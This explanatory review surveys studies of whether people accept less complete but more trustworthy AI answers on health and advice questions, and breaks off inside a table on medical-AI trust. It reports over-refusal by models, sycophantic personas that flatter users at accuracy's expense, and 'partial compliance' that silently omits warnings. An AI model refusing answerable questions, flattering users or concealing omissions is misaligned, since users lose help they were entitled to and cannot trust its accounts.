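# When people accept a less complete AI answer for a more trustworthy one: health, legal and pastoral advice

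## What a trade of completeness for trustworthiness is

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about illness, legal trouble and religious faith. The large language models behind these assistants write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. Developers can make an assistant more careful by having it answer less, qualify more or send people elsewhere. This usually lowers the risk of a harmful error and leaves people with less of what they asked for. Researchers have used surveys, ratings and choice experiments to find out whether people want this trade and whether they know they are making it, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

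### One question, five answers

Take a person with a headache who uses lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks an assistant whether it is safe to add ibuprofen.

A full answer explains that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and that taking the two together can strain the kidneys. It also explains that a single dose carries little risk for most healthy adults, that age, kidney disease and diuretics raise the risk, and that paracetamol is the usual alternative. This gives the person everything they asked for, but any of these half a dozen medical claims may be wrong, and the advice suits an average patient whom the person may not resemble.

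The assistant could hedge by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of the same claims. This removes little content but leaves the person less certain what to do. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues tested hedging in AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, and also lowered their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it.

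Alternatively, the assistant could first ask whether the person has kidney trouble or takes diuretics, so that its answer can fit them. But the person then has to wait longer, type more and disclose medical details, and some people will give up before they get the answer.

A referral sends the person to a pharmacist, who can look up their prescriptions and is accountable for mistakes. How much of a burden this is depends on the time of day and where the person is. A referral makes the response less complete only when it replaces an answer, since the full answer above could end by recommending a pharmacist and still be complete.

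Finally, the assistant could refuse. This avoids a false claim about the two drugs but gives the person no useful information, and they may take the tablet anyway or ask a worse source. A refusal counts as over-refusal when the assistant could have answered correctly and safely. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable ones.

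### Trust, caution and their look-alikes

An answer is complete to the extent that it supplies what the user asked for. Caution is any behaviour that lowers the risk of harmful error but makes the answer less complete. It can include hedging, asking the user questions before answering, referring them to someone else, refusing, and using only checked sources.

Trust is the user's willingness to rely on an assistant. An assistant is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because it is accurate, honest about its limits and acts in the user's interest. People can easily trust the less trustworthy of two answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same query and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant documents that covered the topic well, while the other drew on partly relevant documents or only on the model's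 memory. The workers picked the more reliable answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons. Many favoured the weaker one because it was clearer or easier to act on. Six of the workers did every batch of questions, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the direction of the result is a reason not to treat a trust score as a measure of quality.

Vagueness can also be mistaken for caution. "Effects vary from person to person" withholds information from the reader without protecting anyone. A hedge helps most when it applies only to the doubtful claims. *Why Bother Me Again?* points out that the hedges in Kim's experiment appeared whether or not the answer was correct. Such hedges give people no reason to doubt a wrong answer more than a right one. People still ended up with more accurate answers of their own, presumably because they relied on the model less.

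How much an omission improves an answer's reliability depends on which claims are left out. Suppose an answer about the two drugs contains ten claims. Nine are each 99% likely to be right, and the tenth, an exact safe dose, is 60% likely. If the errors are independent, the whole answer has about a 55% chance of being correct. Leaving out the dose raises that to 91%. Leaving out five of the other claims instead would halve the answer and raise the chance only to 58%.

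Caution can also improve an answer. If the dose is wrong, the answer is better without it in every way, because a wrong dose gives the person nothing they asked for. People notice this at least in part. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the 599 participants rated hallucinated answers as less accurate than correct ones and were less satisfied with them. There is a real trade only when the doubtful claim may well be true. If the dose has a 60% chance of being right, an assistant that leaves it out withholds a correct figure more often than an incorrect one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong figure would do.

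### What makes a trade a knowing one

Choosing the less complete answer is a knowing trade when the person has seen both answers, understands how they differ, and bears the consequences of the choice. Few studies meet all three conditions.

Someone who rates a refusal two stars out of five has not rejected a trade of completeness for trustworthiness. They may be comparing the refusal with the correct, full answer they had hoped for, when the assistant could only have given a wrong one instead. To choose between the refusal and the wrong answer, they need to see both.

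People can see both answers and still not understand how they differ. In the second stage of their study, Łajewska and Balog showed the same pairs of answers again, with truthful notes on where each answer came from or what it left out. Workers now picked the more reliable answer in 165 of 300 comparisons, almost double the earlier count. In the other 135, they did not, even with an accurate explanation. Some workers said that sources did not matter to them on subjective questions.

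The hardest condition to arrange is that people actually give something up. A user who takes the cautious answer loses time or is left with an open question, while one who takes the complete answer may later be harmed by an error. A survey respondent who would "rather hear an honest I don't know" faces neither consequence. Economists call the resulting distortion hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. It found significant bias throughout consumer and transport research and often very little in health. Bias tended to appear in the total sums people said they would pay and in whether they would buy at all. Many studies found none in the rates at which people exchanged one feature for another, which is encouraging for anyone trying to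 measure a trade. But in one pair of experiments in the review, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, a moral good, and not what they would pay for an ordinary voucher. Saying that one prefers honesty to convenience is also flattering, so surveys about AI may well overstate that preference somewhat in the same way.

### Ranking the evidence

The table sets the main kinds of evidence against the three conditions, with the weakest kind at the top.

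| Kind of evidence | Sees both answers | Understands the difference | Bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | No | Rarely | No |
| Rating of a single answer | No | Rarely | No |
| Hypothetical choice | Yes, as descriptions | Yes, if the descriptions are clear | No |
| Choice with consequences | Yes | If the researchers explain it | Yes, often in small sums |
| Observed use | Seldom | Seldom | Yes |

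Opinion surveys ask about answers in general. *Personality over Precision* (2025) asked people whether they would give up some factuality for a tool that was easier to use, more conversational or more personal. People who used both ChatGPT and Google daily were more willing to do this than people who used only Google daily. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) described rules for handling conflicting information to 299 American users, then asked whether they would lose trust in a model that broke the rules and whether they would use it less. It concludes that the rules are relevant to real user behaviour. This conclusion is stronger than the method supports, because respondents predicted their own behaviour and the study did not observe it.

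Ratings are better evidence because the person reacts to an actual answer. But Nahar and colleagues chose the questions themselves, as most researchers do in such experiments, and a participant who didn't need the answer risks nothing by liking a false one.

In one experiment, people's written instructions helped an AI agent predict their choices, but less than their earlier choices did. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with a cash bonus at stake. An agent that saw a person's 13 earlier choices predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an agent with only the written instructions and 65% for one with no information about the person. More worrying for survey research, people could not tell which agent represented them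 better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not statistically different from chance. People are unlikely to find it easier to describe their preferences about medical and legal answers, which, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated odds.

Observed use is at the bottom of the table because the stakes are real, but it belongs there only when users can see an alternative. A person usually gets one answer from one assistant, and if it is wrong, they may find out months later or never. Logs of people returning to a confident assistant are therefore not evidence that they accepted the risk.

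### Measuring the rate of exchange

Most choice experiments rest on a model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to predict how people travel. Its first serious test was to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's railway, which was still under construction. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers and forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

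The model gives every option a utility, a number for how much a person wants it. Utility is a weighted sum of the option's features plus noise. The noise does not mean that people choose at random. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), it stands for whatever the analyst cannot observe about the person and the options. For an AI answer with two features, the formula might be:

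utility = (weight of completeness × completeness) + (weight of source × source) + noise

Write V for the part without the noise. Under a standard assumption about how the noise varies, the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B follows a logistic curve:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = V(A) − V(B)

When the two answers are equally attractive, d is zero and the probability is one half. As A's advantage grows, the probability rises towards one without reaching it. Researchers show people many pairs, record their choices and find the weights that best fit those choices.

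In an example with invented weights, completeness is scored from 0 to 100, each point adds 0.04 to an answer's value (V), and a verified source adds 0.6. A person with these weights will give up as much as 15 points of completeness (0.6 / 0.04) to get the source. They are equally likely to choose an answer with 90 points and no source (V = 3.6) or one with 75 points and a source (V = 3.0 + 0.6 = 3.6). If the sourced answer has 80 points (V = 3.8), people pick it over the unsourced one 55% of the time, compared with 45% if it has 70 points (V = 3.4).

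Economists call that 15 a marginal rate of substitution. *Patient preferences for whole-body MRI or conventional staging pathways*, a study of cancer scans, used such rates to put unlike features on a common scale, and experiments on medical AI report them in units such as minutes of waiting per percentage point of accuracy. If people choose more consistently, both weights grow in proportion, so the rate stays the same. If the weights double to 0.08 and 1.2, for example, people pick the 80-point sourced answer 60% of the time instead of 55%, but the source is still worth 15 points. This is one reason a hypothetical experiment can misjudge how many people would choose an option and still get the rate about right.

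A ranking of features is less robust because it depends on the range of levels the experiment shows. Researchers often rank a feature by the gap in utility between its best and worst levels. If the experiment shows completeness scores from 60 to 100, the gap for completeness is 1.6, and it easily outranks the source. If it shows only 90 to 100, the gap is 0.4 and completeness comes second, even though people's preferences are the same. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a 2026 review of 27 studies, Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that narrow ranges made some features of medical AI look unimportant.

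The ratio is unstable when the weight it divides by is small and uncertain. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that this is a substantive problem for the usual way of calculating what people would pay. The simple model also handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose people split evenly between a full answer and a hedged one, and a developer adds a second hedged answer with slightly different wording. The model predicts that a third of people will choose each answer, but in practice the two hedged answers would mostly split the half who already preferred a hedged one.

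Averages can mislead as well. If half of users would give up 30 points for a source and the other half none, the average is 15, which is true of no user. Newer versions of the model therefore estimate how weights vary from person to person. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fits one to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see two anonymous answers and pick one, call a tie or reject both. Another language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the low end. The average voter picked an answer scoring 7 over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer over one scoring 7 in only 57%. Tentative hedging lowered an answer's estimated appeal by 0.10, slightly less than a drop in accuracy from 10 to 9 did. Length, the closest measure of completeness in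 the data, had a larger effect. Making an answer one standard deviation longer raised its appeal by 0.39, almost enough to make up for a fall in accuracy from 10 to 6.

The votes do not show that people knowingly trade accuracy for length. Voters saw both answers, but nobody told them which was more accurate, and they gave up nothing by voting because they already had both. A low weight on accuracy may mean that they did not care about an error or that they did not spot it. The same doubt applies to the 16% of users who, by the model's estimate, gave accuracy no weight at all.

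## General questions: frank answers, wrong answers and refusals

In a survey, people describing their ideal AI assistant asked for truthfulness more than anything else. But in experiments where people rated answers to everyday questions, they rated false answers higher than refusals, and they liked an assistant less when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. A few experiments also recorded whether people followed an AI's advice, but none of them offered a choice between a cautious assistant and a complete one.

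### What people ask for

The broadest evidence on stated preferences comes from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers in 75 countries. Participants imagined writing the core principles of an AI language model and described, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of replies, and nobody asked for less of it. The next most common request, for a helpful and friendly manner, came up in 23%.

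Sorting the replies involved judgement, and agreement was moderate between the researcher who coded all of them and a second who coded a tenth (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The replies averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first. Someone who wrote about politeness may want accuracy just as much but take it for granted.

Respondents also meant different things by truth. Most described it only with words such as "factual" or "accurate". Some wanted to hear every side of a question so they could make up their own minds, while others wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources. A smaller group mentioned processes such as peer review, and a few wanted knowledge that was unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant that kept to the expert consensus on a contested question about vaccines would satisfy some of these people and look biased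 to others.

Requests to admit uncertainty bear more directly on the trade between completeness and trustworthiness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found many such requests, including pleas not to make up an answer. They counted these under prudence, along with requests for clarifying questions and for several viewpoints. Only 18% of respondents asked for prudence in any form, so by this count at most 18% asked the model to admit what it doesn't know. Rules that make a model refuse were more divisive. Of the 11% who mentioned such guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often because they saw the rules as censorship.

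The survey question did not make respondents choose between truthfulness and other qualities, so they could ask for an assistant that was accurate, friendly and brief and that never refused. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and these users may not have noticed the errors, but people who sincerely want accuracy can evidently still choose a less accurate answer.

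### How people rate false answers and refusals

Nahar and colleagues had the same people rate correct answers, false answers and refusals. They took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as those about swallowing gum. Two AI models wrote a correct answer to each question and then a believable false version, both two short sentences long. For example, the correct answer to whether American lawyers may lie for their clients was no, and the false one was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case. A refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question."

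Each of the 599 American participants saw 18 questions with one response to each. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two (11% of responses) and two groups saw four (22%). At each of these two rates, one group read refusals without a reason and the other read refusals with a short reason, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining responses were correct and half were false. Participants did not know that some answers were deliberately false. They rated their satisfaction with every response and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5.

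| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

The table gives average satisfaction. In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals. Satisfaction fell by about 1.8 points from false answers to bare refusals, more than twice as much as it fell from correct answers to false ones.

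When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Participants who received frequent refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice, which may explain part of the difference. A reason specific to the question might have raised their satisfaction more.

Participants rated false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with about 3.9 for correct ones. A score so near the middle of the scale could come from people who were unsure, or from a mixture of people who believed the answer and people who recognised it as false. The averages therefore can't show whether people knowingly prefer a false answer to a refusal, because they don't separate the satisfaction of people who recognised an answer as false from that of everyone else.

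The ratings still have an awkward implication. Suppose an assistant has a probability p of answering a question correctly. With the figures for rare refusals that come with a reason, the average rating it can expect for answering is:

expected rating = 3.77p + 2.99(1 − p)

The rating for answering never falls below 2.99, while the refusal earns 1.91. An assistant built to collect high ratings would therefore answer even when its answer was certain to be wrong. This matters because developers use people's ratings in training.

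The formula leaves out any harm that a false answer does after the person has rated it. If that harm is worth h points on the same scale, refusing is better when:

h > (1.08 + 0.78p) / (1 − p)

For an assistant with a 10% chance of being right, the harm must exceed about 1.3 points to justify refusing. With a 60% chance, it must exceed 3.9 points, almost the whole gap between the worst and best ratings. Rating points are a crude measure of value, but the calculation shows how much the case for refusing depends on harm.

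Several questions were about health or law, such as what to take for a viral infection, but none concerned a participant's own illness or legal dispute, so a wrong answer was unlikely to harm them. The researchers also avoided polarising topics, including religion. The results are therefore good evidence about people who are casually curious, but weaker evidence about someone who urgently needs to decide whether to take a tablet.

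### Ratings of the assistant as a whole

Participants disliked refusals, but their overall ratings of the assistant did not differ significantly between the five groups. They gave these ratings after the 18 responses, on 13 items covering warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again. The assistant that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), so it is unlikely that refusing lowers ratings by much, at least at the refusal rates tested.

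Part of the reason may be that a few refusals have little effect on an average. Two refusals with reasons among 18 responses lowered a participant's average satisfaction only from 3.38 to 3.21. This result gives little reason to expect that users would be satisfied with a model that refuses half of all answerable questions.

An earlier experiment also found that people tolerate an AI system that sometimes gives no answer. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, had 108 British participants read phrases that shoppers had written and decide whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested a label for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, one version suggested the correct label, another the wrong one, and a third none. Participants gave all three versions similar ratings for performance, competence and trustworthiness.

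Their own accuracy varied much more. They labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when the suggestions were correct, 69% when there were no suggestions and 42% when the suggestions were wrong. On these figures, suggestions for ambiguous phrases improve people's accuracy only if more than about 79% of them are correct, since 0.79 × 76 + 0.21 × 42 is about 69. Yet 56% of the people who saw wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not influenced them.

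Participants gave the three versions similar ratings for trustworthiness. The misleading version scored 5.88 out of 7, and the one that refused to answer scored 5.72. This suggests that software can be cautious without losing much trust, but also that trust is a poor guide to quality. With only about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction, but participants clearly did not mark down the version that misled them.

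Participants rated the answers of assistants that refused some questions as no more accurate than those of the assistant that never refused. Nahar and colleagues had wondered whether refusals would make an assistant's other answers more credible by suggesting that it answered only when it had good grounds.

The participants in this experiment were right, because the design removed correct and false answers in equal numbers to make room for refusals, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A well-designed assistant would refuse mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, so its remaining answers would be more reliable. People might learn to value that over weeks of use, or they might never notice. This experiment could not test which, because its refusals did not make the remaining answers more reliable.

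Participants with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and discomfort with ambiguity, disliked refusing assistants more than the average participant did. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on a short questionnaire before the task rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the refusing ones. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people one standard deviation below average. An option to turn refusals off would probably attract the people least able to catch the resulting errors.

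### Why stated preferences and ratings diverge

The PRISM survey asked about principles that a model should always follow, whereas a satisfaction rating concerns one response to one question. A user can therefore want honesty in general and give an honest refusal one star without being inconsistent, just as a patient can want a doctor who admits ignorance and still leave disappointed when the doctor does.

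Nahar and colleagues' participants were themselves divided when they considered refusals in general. At the end of the experiment they rated the statement "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all". The average was 3.03, about the middle of the scale, with a wide spread. Their ratings of single responses had pointed firmly towards getting some answer. (They also rated a statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information. The average was 4.12, but the paper labels the item reverse-coded and leaves unclear whether a high figure means agreement.)

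This difference suggests that the two measures capture different things. Satisfaction with a single response shows how much a refusal disappoints the person who receives it. A question about the assistant as a whole, or about how assistants should behave, comes closer to measuring which policy people would choose, though respondents still give up nothing by answering either way.

### The wording of a refusal

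The refusals in that experiment were very blunt, and other wording can make a refusal easier to accept. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 480 American participants made 3,840 evaluations of five styles of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer related topic, partial compliance and full compliance. The model refused because an answer might help someone do harm, not because it lacked knowledge.

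Each participant read a question and an assigned motive for asking it. For example, one question asked for classic jokes. In the innocent version, the participant was a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, and in the harmful version the participant wanted jokes to use against particular groups. Participants then rated a response that an AI model had written in advance, using seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions.

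People liked full compliance best and partial compliance second best, whichever motive they had been given. On positive measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, the gap between partial and full compliance was less than half the gap between flat refusal and full compliance. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and flat refusal, with explanations slightly ahead. Redirections resemble referrals, but these pointed users to another topic or to general resources rather than to a qualified person.

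Participants preferred full compliance even when their character had a harmful motive, but these ratings need careful interpretation. Participants were playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in it. Those who did were judging whether the assistant gave their character what the character wanted, not whether it should have. Participants' views on whether it should have also shifted with the response they saw.

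A more serious problem with partial compliance as a model for advice is that it hides what it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without saying so. In answer to the question about lisinopril and ibuprofen, an assistant might write a pleasant paragraph on how painkillers can affect blood pressure in various ways. The person would not know that a specific warning was missing and would have less reason to ask a pharmacist. People may approve of this style partly because they do not notice what is missing, and to that extent they are not knowingly accepting a less complete answer.

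An honest assistant could give the part of the answer it was sure of and say plainly what it had left out and why. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues tested this. Such an answer might keep much of the appeal of partial compliance, because the person still gets something useful, or the admission might frustrate people somewhat, as a refusal does.

### Frank assistants and agreeable ones

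An assistant can also lose approval without withholding anything. Language models tend to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used standing instructions to give GPT-5.4-mini different personas. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told two sycophantic personas to validate the user, one mildly and one strongly, and gave a baseline persona no such instructions.

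All four personas scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary test questions, with no user pushing for an answer. The researchers then tested them on TruthfulQA with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective persona finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic persona 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

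Naveed and Fain then ran two studies with people. In the first, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, including whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, they gave the objective persona an average of 3.73 for trustworthiness and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. They also rated the objective persona as less respectful than any of the others. The sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time in separate tests, so extra flattery may have added little.

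In the second study, 198 participants drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from a persona. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to each draft, compared with about 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, but they were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, which left little room for improvement.

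The low trust ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks. Participants met the objective persona in policy discussions, where no answer was correct and the persona questioned their views. They never saw it defend a correct answer while the baseline gave in. Participants ended 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or how the persona expressed it, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. They also say that the result does not show people knowingly preferring incorrect answers.

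The experiment implies that when people ask for advice, even an accurate and complete answer can lower their trust in the assistant. Someone convinced that antibiotics will cure a cold, for example, can trust the assistant less for correcting them. If tone is the cause, developers can fix this by making the assistant warmer without changing its position, but if the disagreement itself is the cause, some loss of approval is unavoidable.

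### When a wrong answer costs something

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how behaviour changes when people have something to lose from a false answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong.

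People who had access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, but felt nearly twice as confident. When the researchers added rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors, people with access sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined more often, though still far less often than people without the AI.

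This suggests that ratings without stakes understate how much caution people want. It also suggests that stakes have a limited effect, since a fluent answer kept most of its influence even when people stood to lose by following it. The experiments measured how willing people were to say "I don't know" themselves, not how willing they were to hear it from an assistant. Because the advice was always wrong, they also do not show how people respond to an assistant that is usually right.

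In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) examined whether people act on advice from an assistant that sometimes withholds it. They used a series of personal finance decisions. One AI advised on every decision, while the other advised on only some, and participants knew this. The researchers randomly selected the decisions on which the second AI gave no advice and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any effect came from the experience of selective advice rather than from better advice.

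The selective AI increased acceptance of the advice it did give among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, but tended to lower it among those who did not. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Confident people tire of weighing each recommendation against their own judgement, so they get a rest when the AI doesn't give one. People who feel unsure get no such relief, because they still have to make the decision, now without help. Many people who consult an assistant about an unfamiliar illness or a legal threat presumably feel unsure too.

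*Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with professionals about AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research that answers "I don't know" when it lacks the evidence to answer. Participants generally welcomed this in high-stakes work such as drafting policy, and preferred it to speculation. This is again a stated preference, but it comes from people who had used the tool and would have had to answer for its errors.

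One participant disagreed and said that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google". The rating experiments don't capture this, because participants who receive a refusal move on to the next question. A person with a real problem looks for an answer elsewhere, and whether the refusal protected them depends on what they find.

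## Health: what people choose between chatbots

Several studies of health chatbots compare two or more assistants, which comes closer to testing a choice between caution and completeness than rating single answers does. In choice experiments, people cared a great deal about accuracy but were about as reluctant to lose practical advice. People who took their own health questions to two chatbots preferred the one that asked about their situation. Community health workers in India accepted nearly all the wrong advice from the chatbot they liked best, which sounded like a colleague, and rejected nearly all the wrong advice from the one they liked least, which sounded like the health department.

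In the choice experiments, people made hypothetical choices between descriptions. The study of people's own questions measured preferences after use, and the Indian study measured preferences and whether workers said they would follow a piece of advice.

### Accuracy against practical advice

Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, surveyed 957 gynaecology patients at a hospital in Hebei province, northern China. The women chose between two imaginary chatbots at a time, which differed in six features: accuracy, ease of understanding, monthly price, how practical the information was, which subjects it covered, and whether the chatbot collected background information. Each woman made seven choices, one of them a repeat, and could turn down both chatbots.

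The researchers then estimated a weight for each level of each feature, using the kind of choice model described earlier. The table shows four of the six features.

| Feature | Weight of each level |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60%: 0; 70%: 0.561; 80%: 0.511; 90%: 0.637; 100%: 0.940 |
| Practicality | very impractical: 0; less practical: 0.180; more practical: 0.584; very practical: 1.085 |
| Ease of understanding | harder: 0; difficult: 0.207; easier: 0.725; very easy: 0.907 |
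| Price | −0.095 for each yuan per month |

Practicality is the closest of these to completeness. It does not measure how much of a question the chatbot answers, but few people would call a chatbot very practical if it answered most questions by telling them to see a doctor.

Suppose a developer makes a very practical chatbot more cautious, raising its accuracy from 80% to 100% but lowering its practicality by one level. The weights for accuracy and practicality add up to 1.596 (0.511 + 1.085) for the original chatbot and 1.524 (0.940 + 0.584) for the cautious one. Among women who pick one of the two, the model predicts that 52% would choose the original. This is effectively a tie, because the difference of 0.072 is much smaller than the standard error of any of the four weights (0.13 to 0.17). The average woman would pay about 4.5 yuan (64 US cents) a month for the extra accuracy and 5.3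 yuan (75 cents) for the extra practicality.

No real chatbot is always right, so a more realistic change might raise accuracy from 70% to 90% with the same loss of practicality. The model predicts that 60% of women would then keep the less accurate chatbot, because the weights for 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy hardly differ. The women mainly wanted to avoid a chatbot that was right 60% of the time and to have one that was always right. If the original chatbot were right 60% of the time and the cautious one were always right, 61% would choose the cautious one.

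The middle of the scale may be flat because the women were indifferent between 70% and 90% accuracy, or because percentages are hard to picture. A chatbot that is wrong three times in ten makes three times as many errors as one that is wrong once in ten, but the survey did not word it that way. Respondents may also have read some labels differently than the researchers intended, since "difficult to understand" scored slightly higher than "harder to understand", although that difference was not statistically significant.

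The paper's ranking of the features contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that price accounted for only 2.5% of the total importance of the six features, but they based this on the weight of a one-yuan difference. Prices in the experiment ran from 0 to 20 yuan, so the weight for the full range is 20 × 0.095 = 1.90. On that basis, price accounts for about 34% of the total, practicality 19% and accuracy 17%. Over the range they saw, the women therefore cared most about price, rather than least. The trade-off between accuracy and practicality is unaffected because it is calculated directly from the weights of those two features.

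The sample also limits how far the results apply to other people. All the women were patients at one hospital, and three quarters were between 26 and 45. They answered between December 2022 and February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, so few could have had much experience with modern chatbots.

### Listening and symptom assessment in mental health

*Trade-offs in mental health support* (Neuendorf, Angermayr and Scherr, 2026) reports a choice experiment with 1,011 American adults. The researchers asked them to imagine having symptoms of depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, and randomly assigned each person to one source of advice: an AI chatbot, an online health community, a clinician seen online or a clinician seen in person. Each person then chose eight times between two versions of that source. The versions differed in six features, which did not include accuracy.

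For chatbots, the two most important features were attentive listening, with a weight of 1.26, and the ability to assess several symptoms together, at 1.25. Contact with a health community came next at 1.09, followed by support after the consultation (0.87), explanations of medicines (0.83) and the scope of the help provided (0.62). On these weights, people would have almost no preference between a chatbot that listened well but was poor at assessing several symptoms together and one that assessed them well but listened poorly.

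A chatbot can show that it is listening only through what it writes, for example by paraphrasing the user or asking follow-up questions. Some of the preference for listening may therefore be a preference for a chatbot that asks questions before it answers.

The six features came from a survey in which 414 other people judged the importance of 24 features on a scale from −1 to 1. Explanations of medicines scored 0.46, the extent of the information scored 0.20, and the length of the response scored −0.26. By contrast, people who vote on real pairs of answers at Arena clearly favour longer ones, so length may impress people even if they don't consider it a virtue.

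All six features are improvements, so the experiment shows which benefits people would keep over others, but not whether they would give any up for a more reliable answer. Many participants also had little interest in chatbots. When Neuendorf and colleagues asked which source they would actually choose, 61% picked a clinician in person and only 12% a chatbot. The researchers also dropped 387 of their 1,440 recruits because they could not recall their assigned source, which suggests that people easily lose track of such imaginary situations.

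### AI performance and human oversight

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) used a larger and broader sample to study a diagnostic system rather than a chatbot. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI system would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

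The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over the other features. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Mayo Clinic is a prominent American hospital group.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
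| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| AI approved by the FDA | No approval | 11.1 |
| AI certified by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
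| AI certified by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

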